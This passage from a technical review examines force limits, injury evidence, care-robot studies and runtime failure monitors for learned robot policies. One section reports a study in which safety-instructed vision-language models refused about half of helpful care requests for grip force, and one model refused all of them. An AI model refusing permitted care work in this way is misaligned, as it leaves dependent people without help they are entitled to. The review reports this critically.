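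2. The tissue compresses until both are moving at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is v × m_robot / (m_robot + m_human).
3. The force is greatest at this moment. The robot and the body part together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact, and the difference is ½μv², where μ = (1/m_human + 1/m_robot)⁻¹ is the reduced mass.
4. The compressed tissue stores that energy. A spring with stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k).

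Setting the two energies equal gives

F²/(2k) = ½μv²

and therefore a maximum speed of

v_max = F_max / √(kμ)

ISO/TS 15066 derives this formula by assuming that the robot and the person don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any bounce. Real tissue doesn't behave like an ideal spring, but Behrens and colleagues consider a similar model good enough to estimate the peak force.

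Suppose an arm has 18 kilograms of moving parts and carries a 1-kilogram tool. The specification's rule of thumb is to take half the moving mass plus the load, so the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms. For a hand that is free to recoil, the reduced mass is

μ = 1 / (1/0.6 + 1/10) = 0.57 kg

With a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and the 280-newton impact limit, the permitted speed is

v_max = 280 / √(75,000 × 0.57) = 1.36 m/s

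This is fast for an arm working beside people, and is possible because a hand is light and gives way easily. The same robot could approach a chest at only 0.63 m/s, because the trunk moves out of the way more slowly. For a face, where the limit of 65 newtons is not doubled, the speed would be 0.14 m/s.

A trapped hand can't give way at all. Zanella and colleagues represent this by making the human mass infinite, so that μ equals the robot's full effective mass. They criticise ISO/TS 15066 for lowering the force limit for a trapped body part without changing the masses. In this example, the difference is large:

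| Contact with the hand | Force limit | Reduced mass | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to recoil | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Trapped, masses unchanged | 140 N | 0.57 kg | 0.68 m/s |
| Trapped, no recoil | 140 N | 10 kg | 0.16 m/s |
| Trapped, no recoil, robot pushing a 5 kg drawer | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.13 m/s |

The rule of thumb for the robot's mass adds another error, because an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and direction of movement. Zanella and colleagues report that the rule is often too cautious, but that in some postures it underestimates the mass, so the calculated speed is unsafe. A learned policy chooses its own movements, so a developer may not know in advance which postures it will use.

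### The drawer against the limits

In the drawer example, accumulating commands make the arm press on the finger with 150 newtons, which exceeds the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand. The arm would reach that limit after 0.93 seconds. If commands start at the arm's measured position instead, the arm pushes with a steady 10 newtons, or 7% of the limit.

The limit is based on pain rather than injury, so a push of 150 newtons wouldn't necessarily break a finger. In the tests by Behrens and colleagues, most people had begun to feel slight pain in a forefinger when the force through a soft pad reached 150 to 160 newtons. They cite early evidence that bruising and swelling start at about three times the pain threshold. The arm in the example would reach 450 newtons after three seconds if its motors were strong enough and no safety function stopped it.

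How long the push lasts may matter too. The pain tests ended as soon as the volunteer felt pain, so they don't show what happens to a finger under 140 newtons for a minute. A policy with no force input could keep pressing for that long if its inputs stayed the same.

The arm could reach the pressure limit at an even lower force. If the drawer's edge is 4 millimetres thick and presses across a finger 15 millimetres wide, the contact area is 0.6 square centimetres. For trapping by a narrow object, Behrens and colleagues propose limits of 70 N/cm² for the pad of a forefinger and 150 N/cm² for its end joint. If the pressure were even, the arm would reach these limits at 42 and 90 newtons. If commands accumulated, it would pass the lower pressure limit in a third of a second, long before it reached the force limit.

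The earlier calculation also left out the moving mass of the arm and drawer. The drawer was closing at 0.15 m/s, slightly above the 0.13 m/s in the last row of the table. Rearranging the formula gives the peak force when the drawer first hits the finger:

F = v√(kμ) = 0.15 × √(75,000 × 15) = 159 N

The force peaks about 22 milliseconds after contact, but the policy sends a command only every 67 milliseconds. So even the version of the robot that afterwards pushes with only 10 newtons could first hit the finger with a brief force of 159 newtons. The definitions leave unclear whether this blow counts as transient, which would put it under the 280-newton limit, or quasi-static, which would put it over the 140-newton limit.

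These figures are rough, because a real drawer flexes and the arm's effective mass is uncertain. But they suggest that a developer should limit the closing speed as well as the push that follows.

### What conformity proves

In February 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new edition incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, and Zanella and colleagues write that Annex M keeps the contact limits unchanged. The annex is informative, meaning it provides guidance, while the main text has a separate clause on checking biomechanical limits.

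The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains in the introduction that only an application can be validated as collaborative. The application includes the robot, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. An arm that a manufacturer advertises as safe around people can still be unsafe if it has a narrow gripper or carries a knife.

An engineer can check an application by having the robot press or strike an instrument that imitates the springiness of a body part and records the force. A pass shows that the robot stayed below the limits at the tested places, with the tested tool, object and movements. It doesn't show that the policy recognises a person or eases off when it meets resistance, because a policy that receives no force signals could also pass if the robot moves slowly and a separate safety function caps the force.

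A conventional program repeats much the same movements, so an engineer can list the places where the robot might trap someone. A learned policy can take a new path when an object moves or the instruction changes. Retraining can also change its speed, its grip or how hard it presses, even if the robot looks the same. Since the policy replaces the task program, a developer should treat retraining as a change to the application and check whether the old measurements still hold.

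Some safety measures can still work after a policy is retrained. If a reliable cap keeps the force below 100 newtons whatever the policy commands, the force will stay below that limit after retraining. The pressure may still change, because a new behaviour can bring a sharper object or another edge into contact, so a cap that was adequate for carrying boxes may be too high for carrying scissors.

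According to IBF Solutions, the European Union published references to both parts of ISO 10218 in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. If a manufacturer follows them, its machine is now presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover under the Machinery Directive. This presumption doesn't prove that the robot can't hurt anyone.

### Homes, hospitals and public places

ISO 10218-2 applies to industrial workplaces. According to ISO's summary (ISO, 2025), the standard does not cover consumer products for household use, service robots that the public can approach, medical and healthcare uses, or the lifting or transport of people. It also excludes hazards that arise when members of the public or people other than working adults have access. A robot that closes kitchen drawers in someone's home is therefore outside the standard, even if a factory uses the same arm.

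Other standards cover some of these settings. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that do household tasks. IEC 80601-2-77 covers robot-assisted surgical equipment, and IEC 80601-2-78 covers medical robots for rehabilitation. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

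A developer of home robots could still borrow the industrial force limits, but they may not protect everyone in a home. The Mainz study tested healthy adults. Behrens and colleagues recruited people of working age and excluded those with health conditions that could cause complications. Neither study provides limits for a child's finger or an elderly person's fragile skin.

### Is pain a good stand-in for injury?

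One criticism of pain limits is that they are too strict. Behrens and colleagues expect them to make robots slow, and they suggest that researchers discuss whether future standards should also include limits for the onset of injury. If bruising starts at about three times the pain threshold, a robot could press much harder than pain limits allow without causing visible harm.

Pain is also subjective. Emotions and differences in the nervous system affect when a person reports it, and Behrens and colleagues found that pain thresholds differed between men and women at many places on the body. Thresholds can vary even within a small area of skin, so a limit measured at one point may be wrong a few centimetres away.

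Zanella and colleagues explain that injury thresholds based on energy vary less between people and require less knowledge of the contact. But most of the data come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, so they describe severe injuries better than minor ones such as a bruised finger. Energy alone also doesn't show how concentrated the contact is, so a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different effects.

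Behrens and colleagues defend pain limits because the onset of pain is the lowest level of stress beyond discomfort that researchers can measure, and because it normally comes before injury. None of their volunteers suffered even a slight injury. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* tested volunteers up to the most pain they could bear and found minor bruising in very few of them.

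This is good evidence that brief, blunt contact below the limits rarely injures healthy adults. It is weaker evidence about the drawer, where the contact could be narrow and last much longer than in the tests. Until researchers have better data on mild injuries, pain limits are a sensible upper bound, but a home robot may need lower limits.

### Injuries on record

Two accidents show how robots can trap people. In July 2022, *The Guardian* reported that a chess-playing robot in Moscow had broken a seven-year-old boy's finger. Video showed the arm pinching the finger for several seconds before adults freed him. In November 2023, the BBC reported that an industrial robot in South Korea had killed a man who was inspecting it. The robot, which handled boxes of peppers, apparently mistook him for a box and pushed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

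In both cases, the robot kept a person trapped as if it were still handling an ordinary object. The reports support the concern about trapping, but they do not show that training without force data has injured anyone. Neither report says that a learned policy controlled the robot or that missing force data caused the accident.

The best-known legal dispute about the force of a humanoid robot is *Gruendel v. Figure AI*. Figure AI is a California company that develops humanoid robots controlled by a VLA. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that the company fired him for raising safety concerns (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

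Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, reports that Gruendel ran impact tests on the Figure 02 robot. The suit alleges that the impacts were twenty times the threshold of pain, and Gruendel estimated the force at more than twice that needed to fracture an adult skull. The suit also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door and narrowly missing an employee.

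The press reports don't specify which pain threshold Gruendel used. If it was the 130-newton ISO limit for the skull, twenty times that would be 2,600 newtons. In the spring model, stored energy grows with the square of the force, so such an impact would carry 400 times the energy of one at the limit.

Figure AI denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. News coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't appear to mention a ruling, a settlement or a trial date. Because Gruendel is suing for retaliation and wrongful termination, a court could decide the case without determining how hard the robot hits.

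*‘Skull-Cracking Force’* lists the suit's main safety allegations, which include unpredictable movements, unreliable detection of people nearby and the removal of safety features. The suit doesn't attribute the danger to missing force or touch data. The alleged test results concern impacts, and the peak force of an impact depends on the robot's speed and mass before contact. Training the policy on force data would do little to reduce that force unless it also taught the robot to move more slowly near people.

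## Learned policies that touch people on purpose

A robot that dresses, feeds or bathes someone has to touch them, so it can't treat every contact as a fault. When dressing someone, it has to distinguish a sleeve sliding along an arm from one caught on an elbow, often without a clear view. Force readings help, but most of the evidence comes from healthy young adults and mannequins.

### What the cameras miss

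As a robot pulls a garment onto a person's arm, the cloth covers more of the arm. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* that a small change in elbow angle under the cloth can make the garment snag, and that the camera often can't detect the change.

When a robot feeds someone, the spoon or fork blocks its wrist camera's view of the mouth. *Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by adding a utensil to images of faces. Methods from two earlier feeding robots misplaced the mouth by 83 and 110 millimetres. The paper's own method, which combines a camera above the utensil with one below it, was off by 3.7 millimetres. Better cameras can therefore locate the mouth, but they give much weaker evidence of how hard the spoon is pressing, or why.

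### A force limit on a visual policy

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, added force sensing to a dressing robot without retraining the policy that moves it. Simulators can produce realistic enough shapes of cloth on an arm, but not realistic forces, and the thousands of practice runs that a policy needs would be impractical on real people. The team therefore trained the two parts separately:

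1. **Visual policy.** In simulation, a policy learns by trial and error to pull sleeves onto many different bodies. Its input is a set of 3D points on the garment and arm, plus one point for the gripper. Its output is a small movement of the gripper.
2. **Force model.** The team recorded force at the robot's wrist during 264 dressing trials on 11 people. A network learned to predict the next force, d(o, F, a), from the 3D points o, the last five force readings F and a possible movement a.
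3. **Filter.** While dressing someone, the software samples many possible movements, discards those with a predicted force above a threshold τ, and picks the one that the visual policy considers most likely:

maximise π(a | o), subject to d(o, F, a) ≤ τ

If every sampled movement exceeds the threshold, the robot makes the one with the lowest predicted force. This happened in about 4% of steps.

The visual policy itself still receives no force readings. When a sleeve catches, the force readings rise, the model predicts that pulling further in the same direction will exceed the threshold, and the filter selects another movement. The team set the threshold at 5.4 newtons, based on the forces in successful trials, and expected this to be comfortable.

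They then tested the robot on ten new people. The versions without the constraint were the visual policy alone and that policy with about one in ten movements chosen at random. The simulation rows compare the constrained policy with the visual policy alone. The simulator does not report force in newtons.

| Test | Force constraint | Share of arm dressed | Average force above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
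| Ten people | yes | 81% | 0.089 N |
| Ten people | no (two versions) | 71% for both | 0.34 N and 0.39 N |
| Simulation | yes | 74% | 2.65 units |
| Simulation | no | 77% | 45.45 units |

On real people, the constraint reduced excess force by about three quarters and also improved the dressing. Sun and colleagues explain that real garments are often rougher and less stretchy than simulated ones, so the visual policy tended to snag them. Limiting the force steered the robot away from these snags.

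The average excess force is a poor measure of the worst moments. An average of 0.089 newtons could come from one step in 100 at 14.3 newtons, with every other step below the threshold. The robot stopped if the force passed 15 newtons, far below the pain limits for any body region described earlier. But the wrist sensor wouldn't detect a tight cuff concentrating the pull on a narrow strip of skin.

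### When the arm moves

The constrained policy relied on a scan of the bare arm from before the sleeve covered it, so the person had to keep still. Hao and colleagues removed this requirement and gave the force readings to the policy itself. They first trained a visual policy in simulation, then ran it on eight people who moved their arms during 192 trials, and retrained it on those recordings with force as an extra input. The training reward combined dressing progress with a force penalty:

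penalty = −min(1, f/8)²

where f is the measured force in newtons. The penalty grows up to 8 newtons and then stays the same, so the training doesn't discourage a 16-newton pull any more than an 8-newton one. In the later tests on people, a separate rule ended the trial if the force exceeded 18 newtons.

In a simulation with moving arms, the visual policy dressed 36% of the upper arm on average. Adding the earlier force constraint gave 37%, retraining without force input gave 44%, and retraining with it gave 64%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the force input. Hao and colleagues suggest that the constraint helped little because the model can't predict where the arm will move next. The comparison measured only coverage, so the constraint may still have reduced the force.

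In 168 trials on 12 new people, the retrained policy dressed 85% of the whole arm on average, but only 60% when people lowered their arm. With the arm lowered, the garment hid almost all of it from the camera, and some participants pulled hard on the robot through the sleeve. Such pulls may have been rare in the training data. In one failed trial, the garment caught beneath the elbow. The policy also took about a second per step, so only the robot's compliant controller could respond to something as fast as a spasm.

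Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) achieved similar coverage without force input in *Dressing in Motion*. They trained a policy on 210 demonstrations in which people held still. A second program tracks the visible part of the arm and shifts the planned movements to follow it. In tests on nine people, the robot dressed 88% of the arm on average. The garments and arm movements differed from those in the study by Hao and colleagues, so the two percentages don't show which method is better.

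The results in *Dressing in Motion* include comfort ratings but no contact forces. The robot's safety threshold for tool force was 120 newtons, eight times the stopping force in the 2023 study and almost twice the ISO limit for the face. The robot may not have pressed that hard on anyone, but if the sleeve had caught, the policy had no force reading that could have made it ease off before reaching that threshold.

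### Recognising contact at the mouth

A feeding robot needs to identify the kind of contact. Jenamani and colleagues distinguish an accidental bump outside the mouth, a push from the tongue to guide the food, a spasm, and a bite. After a bite the robot should withdraw the utensil, but during a spasm or a tongue push it should yield and move with the person.

The team recorded 3,072 contacts from six people without mobility limitations and trained a classifier on the first 100 milliseconds of each. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections into one number from 0 to 1. Random guessing among four equally common contact types would score about 0.25.

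| Test | Cameras only | Force only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person not in the training data | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Later study with new people | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Later study, after training on each person's own contacts | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Force was more reliable than vision, especially when the people and set-up changed. But even with the best score in the later study, the robot would often misjudge a contact.

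In that study, 14 people without mobility limitations acted out tongue pushes and spasms. The researchers told the robot which type of contact was occurring, so this part tested the response rather than the classifier. A controller that kept moving to its target during a spasm produced a significantly higher peak force than controllers that yielded. Participants were least satisfied with a robot that withdrew at any contact, which suggests that general-purpose anomaly detectors could cause a similar problem if they stop a robot whenever contact looks unusual.

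The full system then fed 13 people with severe mobility limitations, nine of whom couldn't lean forward to take food. The participants generally rated it safe and comfortable. This is the strongest evidence in these studies about the intended users, but only the system's perception was learned, and conventional controllers moved the robot.

A mechanical part can protect the person if the classifier is wrong. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a spoon holder that snaps at about 65 newtons, the ISO limit for the face, without sensors or software. The team tested it by dropping it onto a force gauge, not by feeding people. The holder would not snap under a steady 40-newton push, and a limit for the outside of the face may be too high for the palate or throat.

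### Moving limbs and washing skin

Research on robots that move a person's limbs is at an earlier stage. In *Manip4Care*, Koh and Qureshi (2025) describe a system that grasps an arm and plans a path that keeps the person's joints within published ranges of motion. If the software can't find a next step within those ranges, the robot pauses. They tested the system in simulation and on a mannequin, and assumed the grip never slips.

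This system plans its movements instead of learning them from demonstrations, but its plan, like a force-blind policy, doesn't use the resistance the robot meets. That resistance would reveal when a person with a stiff shoulder reaches their limit, which may be well before the published one. Even a modest force could matter, because a sideways push of 20 newtons half a metre from the shoulder applies 10 newton-metres of torque to the joint. The ISO contact limits cover force and pressure on the body's surface, so they can't be used to judge whether that torque is safe.

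Researchers have started to record the missing signals for bathing. Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues recorded motion, body shape, contact and force while trained clinicians bathed people (*High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, 2026). They describe the dataset as the first of its kind, and used it to control a soft robot hand that washed a mannequin. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) also scores its simulated bathing tasks on peak force, how steady the force is and how close the person's joints come to their limits.

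### Can a language model refuse dangerous contact?

Some robots plan movements with a vision-language model, which can refuse a request. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, tested whether refusals can prevent harm without blocking care. They gave three models an image and asked for the force needed for a task. Some requests were violent, and others were for care, such as massaging a neck or setting a dislocated wrist. As a safeguard, they added an instruction not to injure anyone and to stop if the answer might injure someone.

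The table shows how often the models supplied a force, averaged over the three models. The first row covers 1,800 queries and the second 360.

| Type of answer | Harmful requests, without → with safeguard | Helpful requests, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Force and direction of a movement | 53% → 19% | 50% → 38% |
| Grip force | 67% → 1.7% | 91% → 45% |

The safeguard blocked much of the harm, but it also blocked half of the helpful grip requests. Someone who depends on a robot for care could lose that help because their request resembles a dangerous one. GPT-4.1 Mini still answered every helpful grip request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused them all. Together, the three models answered only about one of the 60 harmful grip requests. These models date from early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

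No robot touched anyone in this study, and Xie and colleagues didn't check whether the forces were suitable. A movement counted as helpful if the request was benign and the force was above a minimum. With the safeguard, the average force in Claude's helpful answers roughly doubled, from 9.4 to 18.5 on a scale without units. The increase may reflect which requests Claude still answered, but it shows that a model can refuse more often without recommending gentler contact.

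Refusals also can't replace force sensing, because a model's refusal depends on the words and an image, before the contact that makes the action dangerous. "Put my cardigan on" is a harmless request even if the sleeve later catches on the elbow, and "close the drawer" is harmless even if a finger is behind the drawer front. Refusals can help against malicious requests, but a robot carrying out a harmless one still needs to measure or limit its force.

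Planning rules can have the same weakness. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed safety rules with preferences that a language model derives from the situation, and a controller enforces them as the robot moves. The rules can limit distance, region, orientation and speed, but not force, so they can keep a knife away from someone but can't limit how hard a washcloth presses. If the robot has no force sensor, the system fills in zeros for the missing readings, as if the arm were touching nothing.

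### What the tests show about frail users

Few of the people in these studies resemble those who most need the robots. The table lists the participants in the main tests.

| Study | Task | Participants | Ages | With mobility impairments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (2023) | dressing | 10 | 19–36 | none reported |
| Hao and colleagues | dressing | 12 | 21–39 | none reported |
| *Dressing in Motion* | dressing | 9 | not given | none reported |
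| Jenamani and colleagues | feeding | 13 | 25–49 | 13 |
| Koh and Qureshi | moving limbs | mannequin | – | – |

Other projects have similar gaps. *WAFFLE* (2025), which uses wearable sensors to decide when to offer a bite, had 15 participants without motor impairments and two with them. According to *CRAB-H* (2026), the OpenRoboCare dataset records 21 occupational therapists performing 15 care tasks, but on mannequins. Wu and colleagues write that the people who most need robotic help are the least represented in the data, partly because recording robots in contact with them is risky.

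Some findings should carry over to frail users, because cloth hides the arm and a snag raises the force at any age. The numbers are less likely to carry over. Sun and colleagues expect their force model to work for older people if it is trained on data from them, but they haven't tested this. Even among younger adults, its average error was about eight times as large for new participants as for those in its training data, although still below 0.05 newtons. A force of 5.4 newtons that a 25-year-old finds comfortable could hurt someone with fragile skin or a painful shoulder.

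The groups are also too small to rule out fairly common injuries. If the feeding robot injured none of its 13 users, its true injury rate could still be about one in five. With an independent injury probability of 0.21 for each user, the chance of seeing no injuries would be (1 − 0.21)¹³, or about 5%.

Healthy volunteers can also say when something is wrong, and participants in both dressing studies with force sensing could ask the researchers to stop. A patient with dementia, little feeling in the arm or no speech may not notice the pressure or be able to report it, so the robot would have to detect the problem itself.

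## Detecting abnormal contact while the robot runs

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a running policy and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Most monitors calculate a score several times a second and compare it with a threshold. They differ mainly in whether they base the score on the policy's inputs, its internal features, the actions it proposes, or separate force and body sensors. This choice is decisive for the trapped finger, because a monitor without a contact signal has to work from the same ambiguous images as the policy.

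### Setting the alarm threshold

Many recent monitors set their threshold by conformal prediction, which uses successful runs to limit false alarms. Suppose a developer has n successful runs and notes the highest score in each. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting up from the lowest, where the brackets mean "round up". With 19 runs and a target of 15%, that is the 17th-lowest score. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top three places, so the chance of a false alarm is 3/20, or 15%. Small samples limit the method. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest score allows a false-alarm rate of up to 1/11, or 9%.

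Some monitors vary the threshold during the task, because scores normally rise and fall as it proceeds. The guarantee then covers the whole run, so at most a share α of successful runs should trigger even one alarm.

The guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses, because a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it for every α. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, points out that a guarantee on detection would also need data from failed runs. For the drawer, that would mean recording runs in which it closes on a rubber finger.

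Average accuracy can also hide a monitor's failure to detect a rare contact state. Suppose a robot closes 1,000 drawers, ten of them on a finger, and its monitor uses only the policy's inputs before contact. As shown earlier, such a monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not a finger is in the way. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would miss nine or ten of the ten fingers but still classify about 94% of all closings correctly. Its balanced accuracy, which gives failures and successes equal weight, would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

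False alarms can also be concentrated in a rare state. If 5% of successful closings involve a sticky drawer, a monitor could raise an alarm on all of those closings and no others, and still meet a 5% false-alarm target. A developer might respond by raising the threshold for high resistance, but a trapped finger also causes high resistance. If a closing that pinched someone is counted as successful because the drawer shut, including its high score in the calibration data can also raise the threshold.

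### Inputs and internal features

FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, introduced, combines a score for unfamiliar inputs with one for uncertain actions. The input score is

novelty = ‖ f(h(o)) − g(h(o)) ‖

where h(o) is the policy's own encoding of its images and body measurements. The network g has fixed random weights, and f learns to copy g's output on successful runs. For a familiar observation f copies well and the score is low, while for an unfamiliar one the two outputs differ.

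To calculate the action score, FIPER draws a batch of action chunks from the policy, sorts the movements for each future step into bins and computes their entropy. If half the samples go round a cup on the left and half on the right, their variance is large, but the entropy stays fairly low because they form two tight clusters. Entropy is therefore less affected than variance by harmless differences between demonstrators. FIPER adds up each score over a short recent period and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

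The team tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, creating failures by changing conditions such as block sizes, target positions and the starting pose of a chair. The best version detected 91% of failures but also raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs, above the nominal target of 1% to 10%. Its threshold has no formal guarantee. A version with a proper conformal band detected 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. Its false alarm rate was probably still above the target because some of the successful test runs were in changed conditions, which the band's guarantee doesn't cover.

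Requiring both scores to be high makes sense for a robot that often encounters harmless new objects. In the drawer example, it makes a missed failure more likely, because the scene is familiar and nearly all the sampled actions are pushes. Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when either score is high if a failure could endanger people. With the conformal band, this rule detected 98% of failures but interrupted 82% of successful runs.

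*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor for VLAs that uses the policy's internal features. A small network g turns the features e at each step into a number, a function σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1, and one version of the monitor adds up the results:

score at step t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

The network learns from both successful and failed runs, and the threshold is a conformal band that changes over time. In simulation, this version reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks not in its training data, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision, so a developer can run it on a large policy with almost no slowdown.

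In the two failed real-robot runs that the paper illustrates, one alarm came only after the policy had frozen and the other only after the object had slipped out of the gripper. SAFE's training may contribute to this delay. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, object that SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the normal movements before anything went wrong. Their monitor learns to give its highest score to the most suspicious step, and its alarms came close to the moment that human annotators marked as the failure.

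However, better training wouldn't help before contact, because a free drawer and a blocked drawer that produce the same inputs also produce the same internal features.

### Proposed actions

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors only the action chunks the policy outputs, so it also works on a closed policy whose internal features are unavailable. For each new chunk, it calculates the size of the commanded movements (the square root of the sum of their squares) and the average squared difference between that chunk and the previous one over the steps they share. A small network combines these two numbers with the elapsed time and a description of the task to estimate the probability of failure. By default, an estimate above a single threshold sets off an alarm, and that threshold is set by conformal calibration with a 15% false-alarm target.

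The drawer example shows what comparing plans can detect. Suppose the policy plans four steps at a time and needs two more one-centimetre pushes, so it plans pushes of 1, 1, 0 and 0 cm. The robot carries out the first step, and the policy plans again.

| Drawer | Old plan for the three shared steps | New plan for the same steps | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, has moved 1 cm | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
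| Blocked, hasn't moved | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.33 cm² |

The blocked drawer gives a higher score because the policy keeps postponing the end of the movement. The monitor can detect a stall without a force sensor, provided that 0.33 stands out from ordinary replanning. But if the drawer is still far from closed, the plan is 1, 1, 1, 1 before and after the stall, and the difference is zero in both cases.

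In simulation, ActProbe did better than SAFE at early detection. Using only the first quarter of each run, it averaged an AUROC of 0.74 on new tasks, compared with 0.65 for SAFE. When the researchers moved the simulation-trained monitor to a humanoid robot without retraining it, it classified only 11 of 24 runs correctly, and SAFE classified five correctly. Neither monitor was useful there, because one of two simple strategies, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right in at least 12 runs.

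Agia's dissertation describes an earlier monitor of the same kind, called STAC, which measures how much the policy's whole distribution of planned actions changes from one decision to the next. It works well when a policy behaves erratically, but it detected only 44% of failures in tests where the policy mostly failed while acting consistently. A policy that pushes steadily on a finger is also failing while acting consistently.

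Agia therefore adds a vision-language model that receives a video of the run so far and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two monitors detected 93% of those failures. The video model took 14 seconds on average to answer, though current models may be faster. Agia argues that failures to make progress don't need urgent intervention. That is reasonable when a robot is stalled against an empty cupboard, but a robot stalled against someone's finger needs to be stopped quickly.

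### Separate force and body sensors

A policy that receives no force readings can run alongside a monitor that does. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025), using a robot arm that plugged in a cable for an electric stove. The policy used camera images and the gripper's pose, and made up to five decisions a second. The monitor used force, torque and joint readings taken 500 times a second, so it had about 100 sets of readings for each decision.

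The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It trains only on normal runs, so it reconstructs normal contact well and unusual contact badly. Each signal's score is its average reconstruction error over the last 100 readings, or 0.2 seconds. The threshold is the highest score in normal runs that the network didn't train on. The monitor raises an alarm if any one signal's score exceeds the threshold.

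The AUROC exceeded 0.96 for the cable task and a second task, driving screws. The failures included a misaligned plug, a blocked screw hole and a push on the robot's wrist that imitated a collision. A blocked hole is mechanically similar to the blocked drawer, since in both cases something stops a movement that normally continues. The monitor did worse at polishing metal, where it reliably detected only severe failures. A wrong grade of sandpaper changes the force much less than a blocked hole does.

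Averaging the error over 0.2 seconds adds a small delay. If a finger suddenly raises the resistance to 7 newtons above what the network reconstructs, the average error is 3.5 newtons after 0.1 seconds and reaches 7 newtons only after 0.2 seconds.

Force monitors don't always raise the alarm first. *Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts* (Willibald, Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) compared a monitor that uses force and gripper pose with one that uses a camera and a description of the current action. The delay below is the time from the start of the problem to the alarm, so a negative delay means the alarm came before the problem started.

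| Monitor | Picking up a box | Pouring juice |
|---|---|---|
| Force and pose | 1.20 s | −0.4 s |
| Camera | 1.23 s | 0.4 s |
| Both, using the more confident one | 0.47 s | −0.3 s |

The force and camera monitors had similar averages for the box, but each was faster at detecting a different failure. When a defect jammed the gripper's slides, the force monitor raised an alarm during the push, while the camera monitor did so only in the last quarter of the movement, when the expected result failed to appear. When the gripper missed the box, the camera monitor was faster because there was no contact for the force monitor to detect. In the pouring task, only the camera monitor detected juice dripping down the side of the bottle. The early warnings of a spill were based on the bottle's position relative to the cup, so they are not evidence for force sensing.

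Following the more confident monitor shortened the delay for the box but could be dangerous at the drawer. A camera monitor might be very confident that a familiar drawer is closing normally and override a correct force alarm. In the pouring test, the camera monitor overrode a force alarm, but that alarm was false. For contact with people, a developer could let a force alarm stand even when the camera monitor detects no problem, and accept more false alarms.

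*Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (Ribeiro, Antypas and colleagues, 2026) tests MADRI, a system that combines vision with the robot's body sensors to monitor a robot as it takes a cup from a person, puts it down, picks it up again and hands it back. Six people each repeated this 12 times, which gave 72 videos and 17 natural failures, such as a dropped cup or a collision. MADRI extracts visual features from each 32-frame video clip, adds joint torques and gripper positions, and uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

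Vision alone could detect anomalies, and adding the robot's own measurements improved detection. These measurements helped most when the arm reached its joint limits, which put prolonged strain on its joints. They also removed some false spikes in the anomaly score based on vision. Adding a third source, a graph of the relations between people and objects, made detection worse. Additional inputs therefore help only if they are accurate and relevant to the failures.

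The evidence is thin because there were so few failures. MADRI also chose each video's threshold afterwards, by trying all possible values and keeping the one that best matched the correct answers. A working robot can't do that, since it doesn't have the answers or the rest of the video. At 15 frames a second, a clip covers 2.1 seconds, which is a long time to wait for a visual alarm if someone's hand is trapped.

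### Warning before the contact becomes abnormal

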